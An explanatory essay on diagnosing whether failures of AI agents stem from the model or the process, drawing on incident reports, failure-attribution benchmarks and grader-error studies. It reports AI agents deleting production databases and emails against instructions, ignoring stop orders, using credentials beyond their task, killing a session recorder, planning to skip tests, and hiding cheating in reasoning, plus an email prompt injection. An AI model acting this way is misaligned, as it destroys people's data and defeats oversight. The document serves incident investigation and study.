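# Finding the cause of failures in human-AI work: when the fault lies in the process and when in the model

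## What it means to say the process failed

When an AI system makes a damaging decision at work, somebody has to find out why. The cause may lie in the *model*, the trained network that produces text and actions. It may also lie in the conditions under which people used the model: the instruction they wrote, the access they granted, and the human check they relied on. Investigators of air crashes and hospital accidents have spent decades separating the faults of pilots and nurses from those of their working conditions, and much of the vocabulary for AI failures comes from them. The right repair depends on the cause, since a better model will not fix a bad instruction. Vendors, developers and users also each have something to gain from one answer or the other.

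An ordinary case shows the difficulty. A small firm has moved its customer records to a new server. Two databases remain on the old one: `customers_2023`, which nobody uses, and `customers_archive`, which the accounts department still reads every month. An employee tells an AI agent to "remove the old database". The agent lists both, picks the archive and requests approval for a delete command. A colleague in a meeting clicks yes, and the agent reports the task complete. Afterwards the firm can think of six explanations without much effort:

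- The wording was loose. "Old" fits both databases.
- The agent had no way to ask. The approval screen offered yes and no, and nothing on it led back to the employee who knew the answer.
- The developer had trained the agent on tasks where a finished job scored and a question did not.
- The agent's account could delete anything on the server, though the job concerned one database.
- The approver did not read the name.
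- The model was weak. A better one would have checked when somebody last used each database.

All six can be true at once. The case is invented, but similar ones have been recorded. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, describes incidents from an internal log of agent misbehaviour. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (a branch is a parallel line of work in a code repository), and the agent issued a command to delete branches from the shared remote copy, although the user may have meant only the local ones. Another user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name on the computing cluster and tried to delete it without knowing whose it was.

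### Model, harness and process

A model only produces output. The software that runs it is the *harness*, which assembles the prompt, keeps the history, offers tools and carries out actions. An *agent* is a model that runs in a harness and takes actions through tools over several steps. Many people call the harness a "scaffold", and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes such terms as becoming unclear faster than people in the field can agree on their meanings.

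The distinction matters because nobody ever observes the model alone. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent tests its harness and model together, and an accident also involves both. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, describes a Meta researcher who told an email agent to suggest deletions but take no action until she agreed. The agent began mass-deleting her messages. According to Huang, its memory system had dropped the instruction. If so, the harness lost a clear instruction, and a smarter model in the same harness would have lacked it too.

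*Process*, the widest of these terms, covers everything around the model that shaped the decision: instructions, harness, tools, permissions, rewards, reviewers and organisation. A *model error* is a wrong decision made when the information, options and incentives given to the system were good enough for a right one. This definition is deliberately strict, so before attributing a bad output to model error, an investigator has to establish that the inputs were good enough.

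An *environment error* is a fault in the task, tools, data, setting or *grader* that blocks success or makes a sound decision count as a failure. The grader is the test, script, model or person that decides whether a run succeeded. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a set of test tasks for agents. One task asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests checked only one location, so an agent could do what the task asked and still fail. In the firm's case, swapped labels on the server's two databases would be an environment error, because the agent could reason faultlessly and delete the wrong database.

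### The last act and what lay behind it

The psychologist James Reason supplied the standard way of separating the event nearest the harm from the conditions that made it likely. *Human error* (Reason, 2000), written for doctors, distinguishes *active failures* (also called active errors) from *latent conditions*. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the system: slips, lapses, mistakes and violations of procedure. Their effect is direct and usually short-lived. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, managers and people who write procedures, and they can lie dormant for years before combining with an active failure and a local trigger. Reason compares a system's defences to a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where harm gets through when the holes line up.

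When an agent causes a failure, the command that does the damage corresponds to the operator's unsafe act. Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* gives an unusually full account of such a command. On 26 February 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, destroyed the infrastructure behind his online course platform, including a database with two and a half years of student submissions. Grigorev managed it with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and records them in a "state file". He had changed laptops and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure, and the agent began to create it all again. He stopped the run and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

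While it did so, he fetched an archive containing the old state file. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the temporary state file with the production one. The agent then proposed running `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything listed in the state file, because this would be cleaner than removing the duplicates one by one. Grigorev, who had not noticed the swap, thought the proposal was logical and let the agent run the command.

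The active failures were the destroy command and Grigorev's decision not to stop it. The underlying conditions included a single Terraform setup for two separate projects, which the agent had advised against and which saved him perhaps $5 to $10 a month, and a state file stored on only one machine. The database also had no effective protection against deletion, and its automatic backups were deleted with it. Grigorev added in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he had been running the agent with permission checks switched off.

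Fortune (2026) attributed this to one "root cause", a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Without that mistake there would have been no duplicates to delete, but the failure also depended on the shared setup and the missing deletion protection. The laptop mistake looks like the root cause mainly because it came early.

### Contributing factors and joint causes

Air accident investigators have a better term, *contributing factor*. IFALPA's *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023), a position paper from the international federation of pilots' associations, quotes the definition in Annex 13, the international standard for such investigations. A contributing factor is an action, omission, event or condition which, "if eliminated, avoided or absent, would have reduced the probability" of the accident, or made its consequences less severe. The definition is counterfactual,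 meaning that it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Deletion protection would probably have prevented the loss of Grigorev's database. An independent backup would not have, but it would have spared him the 24 hours he waited for Amazon's cloud division, AWS, to restore a hidden copy. The lack of each was therefore a contributing factor.

Some factors meet a stricter standard and are *necessary*, meaning that this failure would not have happened without them. Several factors can each be necessary for the same failure. In the old database case, the archive would have survived if the employee had named the right target, if the account had been unable to delete the archive, if the approver had read the command, or if the model had checked who still used it.

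Some invented figures show what follows for the question "model or process?". Suppose the agent, given the loose wording, picks the wrong database in 30 runs out of 100, and the approver lets 90% of the wrong picks through. The firm then loses the archive in 27 runs out of 100 (0.30 × 0.90). Now change one thing at a time:

| Single change | Wrong picks | Wrong picks that get through | Losses per 100 runs | Fall in losses |
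|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 90% | 27 | |
| Instruction names the database | 2% | 90% | 1.8 | 93% |
| Account cannot delete the archive | 30% | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| Approver reads the name | 30% | 10% | 3 | 89% |
| Stronger model | 3% | 90% | 2.7 | 90% |

The falls add up to 372%, so they cannot be shares of one total, and a finding of "70% process, 30% model" would have no clear meaning here. Both the model and the process were at fault, since either replacing the model or making any one of three changes to the process would have prevented most of the losses.

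A real case with the same structure occurred in April 2026, when an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless somebody explicitly asked for them. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026), the agent ran into a mismatched credential during a routine task in a test environment, looked for a fix without stopping to ask, and found an access token in an unrelated file. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* relays the founder's account that the cloud provider let a single call wipe the backups as well. If these reports are right, the agent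 had a clear prohibition and the option of stopping, which points strongly to a model error. The stray token and the design of the backups also contributed.

None of this determines who deserves blame. The Annex 13 definition states that identifying a contributing factor implies neither fault nor legal liability, and *Report on Agenda Item 1.4* (2008), from ICAO, the UN aviation agency that maintains the standard, applies the same disclaimer to the word "causes". IFALPA wants investigators to stop using "causes", arguing that journalists often read only the paragraph under that heading and conclude that someone is to blame. Blame depends on what somebody owed to others and could reasonably have done, while liability depends on contracts and statutes. Grigorev separates blame from cause. He calls the incident his fault, and he also told Rootly that the real problem was a process that let the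 agent reach production at all.

Companies in a public dispute have less reason to be so careful. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* describes a press report that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, brought down an AWS service in late 2025 by deciding to "delete and re-create the environment". Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same interruption. A spokesperson told The Stack that it was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". AWS nonetheless introduced mandatory peer review for production access.

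Amazon may well be right about the access controls. But an overly broad role explains how the tool was able to delete an environment, not why it did. By saying "not AI", Amazon, which sells the tool, treats one necessary factor as if it excluded the others.

### Three categories for agent incidents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) extends this tradition to AI agents and sorts the possible causes into three categories.

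*System factors* are features of the agent's development and design that stay the same from one use to the next: training and feedback data, learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding. *Contextual factors* are specific to a deployment: how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had and what information it could get. *Cognitive errors* are flaws in what the agent then did, divided into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. "Cognitive" here describes observable behaviour and does not imply that the agent has a humanlike mind.

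In the firm's case, training that favoured finished jobs is a system factor, while the loose wording and the wide access are contextual factors. The cognitive error could have been in observation (the agent never looked at the access log), understanding (it took "archive" to mean "disused") or decision-making (it registered the doubt and went ahead anyway). Ezell and colleagues use the categories to generate such hypotheses, but an investigator needs activity logs and system documentation to test them.

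The categories overlap, as Ezell and colleagues concede. They give the example of a reward function, the rule that scores an agent's behaviour in training, which is part of the system but encodes a goal that comes from the task. They advise putting such a factor in whichever category best helps to identify a fix, or in both. This works for repairs but less well for assigning fault, because a developer and a customer can put the same reward function in different categories and each conclude that the other is at fault.

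System factors include both training data, which shaped the network itself, and the system prompt, which someone can rewrite in an afternoon, so calling something a system factor doesn't mean the model is at fault. Whether the training reward counts as part of the process depends on who can change it. The developer can, so for the developer it is process, but the firm with the lost archive bought a model that already had the habit, so for the firm it is part of the model.

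Anthropic instead sorts dangerous actions by why the agent takes them. An agent may be overeager and do more than the user would approve, make an honest mistake about what an action will affect, follow instructions that an attacker planted in its inputs, or pursue a goal of its own. The company said it did not then see the last of these in practice. The post describes an agent that misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote branches, and attributes this to overeagerness, which is a property of the model. Later, it explains why Anthropic's new safeguard would block "clean up old branches" by citing the vagueness of the request. The same incident can involve both an overeager model and a vague request.

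### Hindsight

Anyone who investigates a failure knows the outcome, which the people who made the decisions did not. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports experiments in which people who learned that an event had happened judged it to have been more likely and changed their minds about which facts had been relevant. They were largely unaware of the effect. PSNet's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2005), a summary on a patient safety site, repeats his term for it, "creeping determinism".

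The experimental evidence for this well-known idea is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists three attempts to repeat the original experiment. One, with 890 participants, found a moderate effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The atlas records the other two as failures, and one of those, from 2025, concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly.

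To guard against hindsight bias, investigators judge a decision on what the decision-maker knew, and could have found out or done, at the time. This rule holds whatever the size of the bias, since no decision can use facts that arrive after it. The name `customers_archive` looks like a warning after the loss, but beforehand "archive" was a fair synonym for "old", and an approver who saw only the name had little reason to stop. That judgement changes if the approval screen also showed that the accounts department had read the database the day before.

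The rule can give different results for different participants. Grigorev did not know that the state file had changed when he let the destroy command run, but the agent had unpacked the archive, so that information had appeared in its session. This points to a model error, provided the harness still had the information in the model's context when the agent proposed the command.

### A claim that could turn out false

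The opposite mistake is to find a process failure everywhere. Reason calls latent conditions "inevitable" in every system, because every design decision can introduce some. An investigator who looks for vague instructions and overly broad permissions will find them even in firms where nothing went wrong that day. *Individual and Collective Mindfulness*, a chapter on unusually safe organisations, says that they assume an isolated failure probably has many causes upstream. This assumption is excellent for prevention, but it is not evidence about a particular failure, because the organisation held it before investigating.

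Huang's essay has a similar problem. It places agent failures in the gap between what users authorise and what agents produce, which is useful for people who design approval systems. But any harmful result that the user did not want involves such a gap, however capable the model was.

The counterfactual definition alone does not solve this, because it admits too many causes. Grigorev's database, for example, would also have survived if he had never planned a second website. A useful process claim must specify a condition, a realistic alternative and the difference that the alternative should make. "Had the instruction named `customers_2023`, the agent would have deleted the archive far less often" meets this standard, while "Oversight was inadequate" does not. The firm can test the claim about the instruction with a *controlled rerun*, repeating the case many times with only the wording changed.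 If the agent deletes the archive just as often when given the right name, the wording was not a contributing factor, even if it looks careless.

Some conditions can't be rerun this way. The firm can't recreate the afternoon when the approver was distracted, so it may have to rely on weaker evidence, such as how many other bad commands the approver let through that month.

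## Securing the record and finding the step where the run went wrong

Every test of a failed run depends on a record of it, and people soon alter that record by restarting the software, installing an update or asking the agent to explain itself. Sometimes the agent destroys the evidence while it works. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs and found one in which the agent killed the process that was recording its session. The benchmark still scored the task as solved. An investigator should therefore stop the agent and copy everything to a place where the agent's account cannot write before asking questions or changing anything.

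Suppliers also delete logs. When Ezell and colleagues wrote their framework in 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. A firm with such an agreement has only the logs it keeps itself.

### What to save

Ezell and colleagues link each kind of record to the causes it can reveal. Their list covers activity logs, system documentation and information about tools, but it has no separate entry for human approvals, which matter whenever a person approved an action.

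| What to save | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| System prompt and user messages, word for word | Did the instruction settle which action and object the user meant? |
| Exact versions of model and harness, with their change logs | Did somebody change the system shortly before the failure? |
| Settings, such as reasoning effort, temperature (how random the output is) and random seed | Can anyone repeat the run under the same conditions? |
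| The complete input to the model at each step, including summaries of earlier conversation | Did the model have the instruction and the relevant facts when it acted? |
| Inputs and outputs of every tool, with error messages | Did a tool return wrong or incomplete information? |
| State of the affected files, databases and agent memory, before and after | What did the agent change? |
| Permissions, and where each credential came from | What could the agent do, and who gave it that access? |
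| Approval requests as they appeared on screen, with the answers | What did the approver have to go on? |
| Timestamps | In what order did things happen, and could anyone have intervened? |
| The model's written reasoning | Which explanations deserve a test? |

Ezell and colleagues recommend separate logs for each component, because the software around the model has its own inputs and outputs. For example, a coding agent may fail to fix a bug because the harness passed on only some of the error messages. If only the model were logged, the failure would look like carelessness by the model.

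Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to illustrate what an investigator can't establish without such records. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions and get the assistant to reveal confidential data. Public advisories showed that Copilot's filters had let the email through, but not whether the model mistook the hidden text for a user's request or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. An investigator would need the model's inputs and reasoning to tell these two errors apart.

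### What the model saw: the OpenClaw case

The conversation a user can scroll through may differ from what the model received. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. When a long session approaches that limit, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary. In OpenClaw, an agent people run on their own computers, this step is called "compaction".

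The agent in the email case from Huang's essay was OpenClaw, and the Meta researcher was Summer Yue, a director of alignment. In her February 2026 account, reproduced in Willison (2026), Yue says her instruction to wait for approval had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction", she wrote.

The software's documentation makes this plausible but doesn't show that it happened. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, the harness summarises older turns and keeps recent messages intact, so an instruction from the start of a long session would be among the first to be summarised. TechCrunch's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* suggests that the agent may have gone back to its instructions from the test inbox, but notes that TechCrunch could not verify the incident.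 Yue had doubts as well. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her saying that she had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from the agent's files, and wondering whether she had missed one.

Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent kept going after Yue told it to stop. Her screenshot shows her asking the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then telling it to stop three times in three minutes while it went on issuing commands. Compaction should have left these messages alone because they were recent. The harness may have held them in a queue until the agent had finished, so that the model never received them, which would be a fault in the harness. Or the model may have received them and carried on despite a clear order to stop, which would point to a model error.

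A fairly simple test can show whether the model still had the original instruction. The harness saves each summary in the session transcript, and OpenClaw keeps the full history on disk, so an investigator can open the last summary before the first deletion. If the instruction to wait is there, the model had it and deleted the emails anyway. If it is missing, the investigator should also check the memory files, because the harness prompts the agent to save important notes before compaction. An instruction missing from both places would confirm Yue's explanation. Even then the model might share some of the fault, since a model usually writes such summaries, but the harness's designers are responsible for relying on a summary to preserve a safety instruction.

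After the incident, the agent told Yue that it had written her rule into its memory. Anyone who opened the memory files the next day would have found an instruction to get approval first, and might have concluded that the agent had ignored it. Investigators therefore have to copy the record before they talk to the agent.

### When the harness changes and the model does not

In March and April 2026 users of Claude Code complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

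| Dates | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default reasoning effort went from high to medium, to shorten delays | Users found Claude less intelligent |
| 26 March to 10 April | The harness cleared old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug repeated this on every later turn | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| 16 to 20 April | A new line in the system prompt limited the length of answers | Scores on one evaluation fell by 3% |

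The company says its API, which other programs use to call the models directly, was unaffected. Someone who compared Claude Code in February and late March, using Opus 4.6 both times, would have seen a real decline and could easily have blamed the model. Checking the harness version, the effort setting and the input at each turn would have corrected that impression.

This is a company's account of its own product, but an independent audit gives some support for the symptoms. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower (InfoQ, 2026). The post-mortem does not confirm all her claims. Her data could show that behaviour had changed, but they are weaker evidence of whether the model or the harness was responsible, because session files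 record the two working together.

Anthropic had trouble finding the causes even with full access. Each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule, so the overall effect looked like random variation. The bug appeared only in sessions left idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it from the company's engineers, who needed more than a week to confirm it. They found the effect of the length limit by *ablation*, removing one line of the system prompt at a time and measuring what happened. InfoQ adds that Anthropic's staff had been using different builds of Claude Code from the public, so a successful internal test was poor evidence of what customers had experienced. For the same reason, rerunning a failure on the current version may not show an investigator what happened in the original run.

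### Finding the decisive step

Once the record is safe, the investigator can look for the step where the run went wrong. The most obvious error is a poor guide to that step, because one mistake makes others more likely. In the software engineering runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this problem "downstream contamination". In one of their examples, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and lands on an irrelevant page. Its later attempts to recover look worse than the click, so a method that scores each step separately tends to identify them as the source of the failure. A failed run can also end with a step that looks correct on its own, as 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use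 runs in Rahman's data did.

Researchers call the search for the responsible step and agent *failure attribution*. In the automated version, a language model reads the transcript and names both. What counts as the *decisive step* depends on the definition. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, define it as the point at which failure becomes inevitable:

*t\** = the smallest *t* such that every feasible continuation of steps 1 to *t* ends in failure

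*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the step where a run went wrong counterfactually, as the earliest erroneous step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Rahman and colleagues look for the first mistake, and count a step as a mistake only if the agent committed to it, it was wrong on the evidence available at that point, and it took the task off course.

These definitions can give different results for the same run. Suppose the firm that lost its customer archive has replaced the approving colleague with software. A planner picks the target, a checker must reject any database that is still in use, and an executor runs the command. There is no backup.

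| Step | Component | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Lists both databases, with the date somebody last read each |
| 2 | Planner | Picks `customers_archive`, although the accounts department read it yesterday |
| 3 | Checker | Approves the choice without comparing the dates |
| 4 | Executor | Deletes the archive |
| 5 | Planner | Reports that the job is complete |

The formula, read literally, gives step 4, because until then the executor could still have declined to run the command. But Chen and colleagues add that when a component has the job of catching an error, the decisive step is the one where it fails to do so, which here is step 3. The counterfactual definition gives step 2, since picking `customers_2023` there would have saved the archive, and step 2 is also the first mistake. So the executor, the checker and the planner can each be "the responsible agent", depending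 on the definition. An investigator who names a decisive step has to state which definition they used.

The example also shows why papers report two kinds of accuracy. *Step accuracy* is the share of runs in which a method picks the step that human annotators marked. *Agent accuracy* requires only that the step belongs to the right agent. Suppose the annotators marked step 2, where the planner chose the target, and a method picks step 5, the planner's closing report. The answer is wrong for step accuracy but counts as correct for agent accuracy. Because the planner took three of the five steps, picking a step at random would give the right agent 60% of the time and the right step 20% of the time.

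### How well automated attribution works

The oldest widely used benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems and records only what the agents wrote, not what they received. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent commercial models on Who&When, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. TraceElephant, by Chen and colleagues, contains 220 failed runs and includes the agents' full inputs. TRAVERSE, by Rahman and colleagues, uses long runs in software engineering, computer use and science.

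| Source | Runs | Method | Right step | Right agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, about 9 steps on average | Five commercial models, simply prompted | 43–52% | 57–67% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, about 29 steps on average | The same five models | 25–39% | 57–82% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, all 184 | DeFA, with three different models | 49–53% | 69–72% |
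| Chen and colleagues | TraceElephant | An agent that searches the trace | 30% | 66% |
| Rahman and colleagues | TRAVERSE, software engineering | Best of six large models | 27% | |
| Rahman and colleagues | TRAVERSE, computer use | Best of six large models | 32% | |

The differences between models in Zheng's tests mean little. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short and 28 long runs, so a single long run would change a score by almost four points. The models' overall accuracy is more informative. On long runs, they name the wrong step more often than the right one.

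Finding the step is difficult partly because people disagree about which one it is. When experts labelled the TraceElephant runs independently, their agreement on the step was 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Rahman's annotators reached 0.73 on a similar measure. Some of the models' "errors" may therefore be cases where people disagree too. Other results suggest that the models could do better. Zheng and colleagues found that Qwen 7B, a small open model, identified the right step in at most 14% of short runs, whereas a simple classifier using the model's internal activations found it in 48%.

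Deng and colleagues also tested AgentRx, a method by Barke and colleagues that looks for violated constraints in a run, validates them and passes them to a judging model. On Who&When, AgentRx found the right step in 36–40% of runs, compared with 15–18% for a weak baseline in which the judge read the whole transcript. It beat binary search, where the judge repeatedly decides which half of the run contains the error, by only one to seven percentage points, and it named the right agent less often than the whole-transcript baseline did. On a second benchmark, Who&When Pro, it had no consistent advantage. The ranking deserves some caution because Deng and colleagues have a rival method, DeFA, which came first in these tests.

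Accuracy also depends on the kind of error. The second benchmark, Who&When Pro, uses planted errors, and simply reading the whole transcript found the right step about 70% of the time. It also accepts more than one answer for some runs, which accounts for part of the difference from the first benchmark. Still, a vendor's figure from planted errors probably overstates how well its tool will locate accidental ones.

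Full traces help a good deal in finding the step where a run went wrong. The search agent in Chen's study found the right step in 17% of runs when it had only the output, and in 30% when it also had the inputs and the description of the system. The paper's headline figure, a 76% improvement, is this 13-point gain expressed in relative terms. Removing only the inputs cut accuracy to 19%, so the inputs account for most of the benefit. Chen and colleagues also judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from the agents' output. Rerunning parts of a run to check the method's guesses raised step accuracy from 30% to 33%.

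The tools are biased towards the end of a run, where the damage is visible, and early errors remain especially hard to find. In Magentic-One, a system where an orchestrating agent directs several specialists, the method found the decisive step in 8% of runs when it was in the first third, and in 52% when it was in the last third. This makes faults in the process harder to investigate, because a misreading of the instruction usually happens near the beginning.

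They can still save time by suggesting where to start reading. The judge that read whole Who&When transcripts identified the exact step less than a fifth of the time but came within three steps in 61–73% of runs. This helps little on a nine-step run, where "within three steps" can cover most of the transcript. It would be useful on a hundred-step run if the accuracy held up, but Rahman and colleagues found that accuracy falls as runs get longer.

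### What a step number leaves out

In all these benchmarks, the answer is the number of a step in the run and the agent that took it. Scoring higher on them would therefore not make it possible to trace a failure to the instruction or the training reward.

Without the dates in step 1, the planner in the five-step run would have two databases, the instruction "remove the old database" and no way to tell which one was meant. Step 2 would still be the earliest step where a different choice would have saved the archive, so a method that has to name a step would probably still return "planner, step 2". An annotator who has to mark one step would probably do the same. A tool could then score 100% on such cases while attributing every failure caused by an ambiguous instruction to an agent.

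Rahman and colleagues also allow the answer that a run contains no mistake. This answer is possible in the changed example because they count a step as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and the planner had no evidence to misread. They also found that about 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point. Some of these failures built up gradually, and a broken task or grader can also fail a run in which every step was sound, so the lack of a turning point doesn't mean that the process caused the failure.

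A failure taxonomy can give more information than a step number. MAST, by Cemri and colleagues, draws on more than 1,600 traces and sorts failures of multi-agent systems into 14 modes. These cover design, coordination and verification, and include failing to ask for clarification. That label fits the planner in the changed example much better than "wrong choice at step 2" does. But it describes only the planner's behaviour, so it applies equally whether the planner could have asked the employee or had no way to ask. The investigator still has to find out from the harness which was the case.

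The finer labels are also less reliable. Rahman and colleagues sorted 6,967 mistakes using a list of 88 types in ten families. Two language models that applied the list agreed moderately well on the family (0.66, where 1 is perfect) but poorly on the exact type (0.30). Label counts can also mislead. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, were the largest family, but only 35% of them were new errors, compared with 69% of reasoning errors. The other faulty actions followed from something earlier, so a team that fixed the most frequent label first would mostly be working on the effects of earlier problems.

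After choosing a candidate step, the investigator should read its complete input before judging the output. If the input contained the instruction and the relevant facts, the step may be a model error, provided the system also had the right options and incentives. If the input was incomplete or wrong, the investigator should next examine its source, which may be another agent, a tool, the harness or the person who wrote the request.

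### What written reasoning can show

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning often suggests a cause faster than anything else in the log. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI evaluation in which an agent wrote in its reasoning that it planned to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. If the firm's planner had written "accounts read the archive yesterday, but the name suggests it is old", the investigator would have reason to think that the model had received the date but given more weight to the name.

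But Ezell and colleagues point out that the reasoning a model writes is not always the reasoning that produced its action. They also cite a finding that models penalised in training for reasoning about cheating can learn to hide the behaviour. Tidy reasoning is therefore weak evidence of a sound decision, and weaker still if the developer trained the model on how its reasoning looked. An investigator can ask the developer whether it did so, but only the developer can check the answer.

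The absence of doubt also doesn't prove that the model lacked the information. In 38.5% of the runs with a first mistake, Rahman and colleagues found no sign in the later reasoning that the agent had noticed it. Without an error message, an agent caught its own mistake in only about one run in seven.

A session file can also contain reasoning that was no longer in the model's input. Laurenzo's session files contained 17,871 blocks of reasoning, but in sessions affected by the Claude Code bug, the harness had stopped sending most of the reasoning back to the model. Someone reading such a file might see Claude make a plan and then ignore it, when the plan had dropped out of the model's input. Investigators therefore have to check written reasoning, like everything else, against the input for each turn.

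An explanation the agent gives afterwards is even less reliable. OpenClaw's agent told Yue that she was right to be upset and that it had violated her instruction. By then her complaint was part of its input, and a model would probably produce a similar apology whether it had ignored the instruction or never received it. The "admission" by the agent that deleted PocketOS's database has the same weakness. Investigators can use both explanations to form hypotheses for a controlled rerun, but neither establishes what caused the failure.

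## Checking the verdict, the task and the environment

The verdict that a run failed needs checking before anyone diagnoses the model. It may have come from a test script, a monitoring alert, a customer or a manager. If it is wrong, an investigator who searches for the decisive step will explain a failure that never happened.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorts recorded failures under four labels. In the examples below, the firm with two databases now names `customers_2023` in the instruction and runs an automatic check after each job.

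| Verdict | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine failure | The result does not satisfy the task, and a person grading it would also reject it | The agent deletes `customers_archive` |
| Grader error | The result satisfies the task, but the grader rejects it | The agent deletes `customers_2023`, but the check passes only an empty server |
| Broken task | The instruction is impossible, the reference answer is out of date, or the environment blocks the work | Somebody switched off the old server before the job began |
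| Unclear | The saved evidence cannot settle the matter | The archive is gone, but no log shows which command removed it |

Dong and colleagues wrote these labels for benchmarks, where the only issue is whether the agent completed the task. At work an agent can also do damage, and a broken task does not excuse that. An agent that finds the old server switched off should report that it can't do the job. If it instead deletes a database on another server, the switched-off server explains why the job remained unfinished, but the deletion has to be judged separately. In the PocketOS case, as reported, a mismatched credential interfered with a routine task. That was an environment error, but it did not require the agent to delete a database.

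### How often a recorded failure is wrong

Computer-use agents operate websites and desktop programs through the screen. Dong and colleagues took 150 public recordings of agent runs that the graders of five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two models from different vendors, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, independently labelled every run from the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' answers or each other's. These were the 74 runs on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure, and 30 on which they agreed. The final labels came from the people for those 104 runs, with disagreements resolved by majority vote, and from the models' shared answer for the other 46.

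Of the 150 verdicts, 23 were wrong (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). Grader errors accounted for 10.7% of all verdicts and broken tasks for 4.7%.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Runs | Grader errors | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Desktop programs | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | Copies of websites | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
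| VisualWebArena | Web tasks that need images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | Business software | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | Questions about the live web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

In one WebArena run, the agent had to look through the top ten posts about books and find those that recommended a single book. It correctly listed all five, but the grader marked the run as a failure. An OSWorld task about the battery percentage was impossible because the virtual machine had no battery. By contrast, an agent in WorkArena genuinely failed when it clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results".

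The types of error follow from how each benchmark works. WebArena compares answers with stored text, so it can easily reject a good answer in an unexpected form. AssistantBench sends agents to the live web, where they ran into dead search engines and CAPTCHAs. WorkArena checks particular records and fields in a database, and Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts there. But the samples are small. By the same method, no errors in 24 runs is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%, and five errors in 23 runs with a rate from 10% to 42%.

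The overall interval accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes by the judges. On the 104 runs that all four judges labeled, the share of verdicts they called wrong ranged from 7.7% for Claude Sonnet to 20.2% for one of the human groups. The two human groups gave the same label to 85.6% of these runs, a chance-corrected agreement of 0.59. Agreement on ordinary runs is probably higher, because this set included every run on which the models disagreed. Even so, an investigator should ask a second person to check a disputed verdict.

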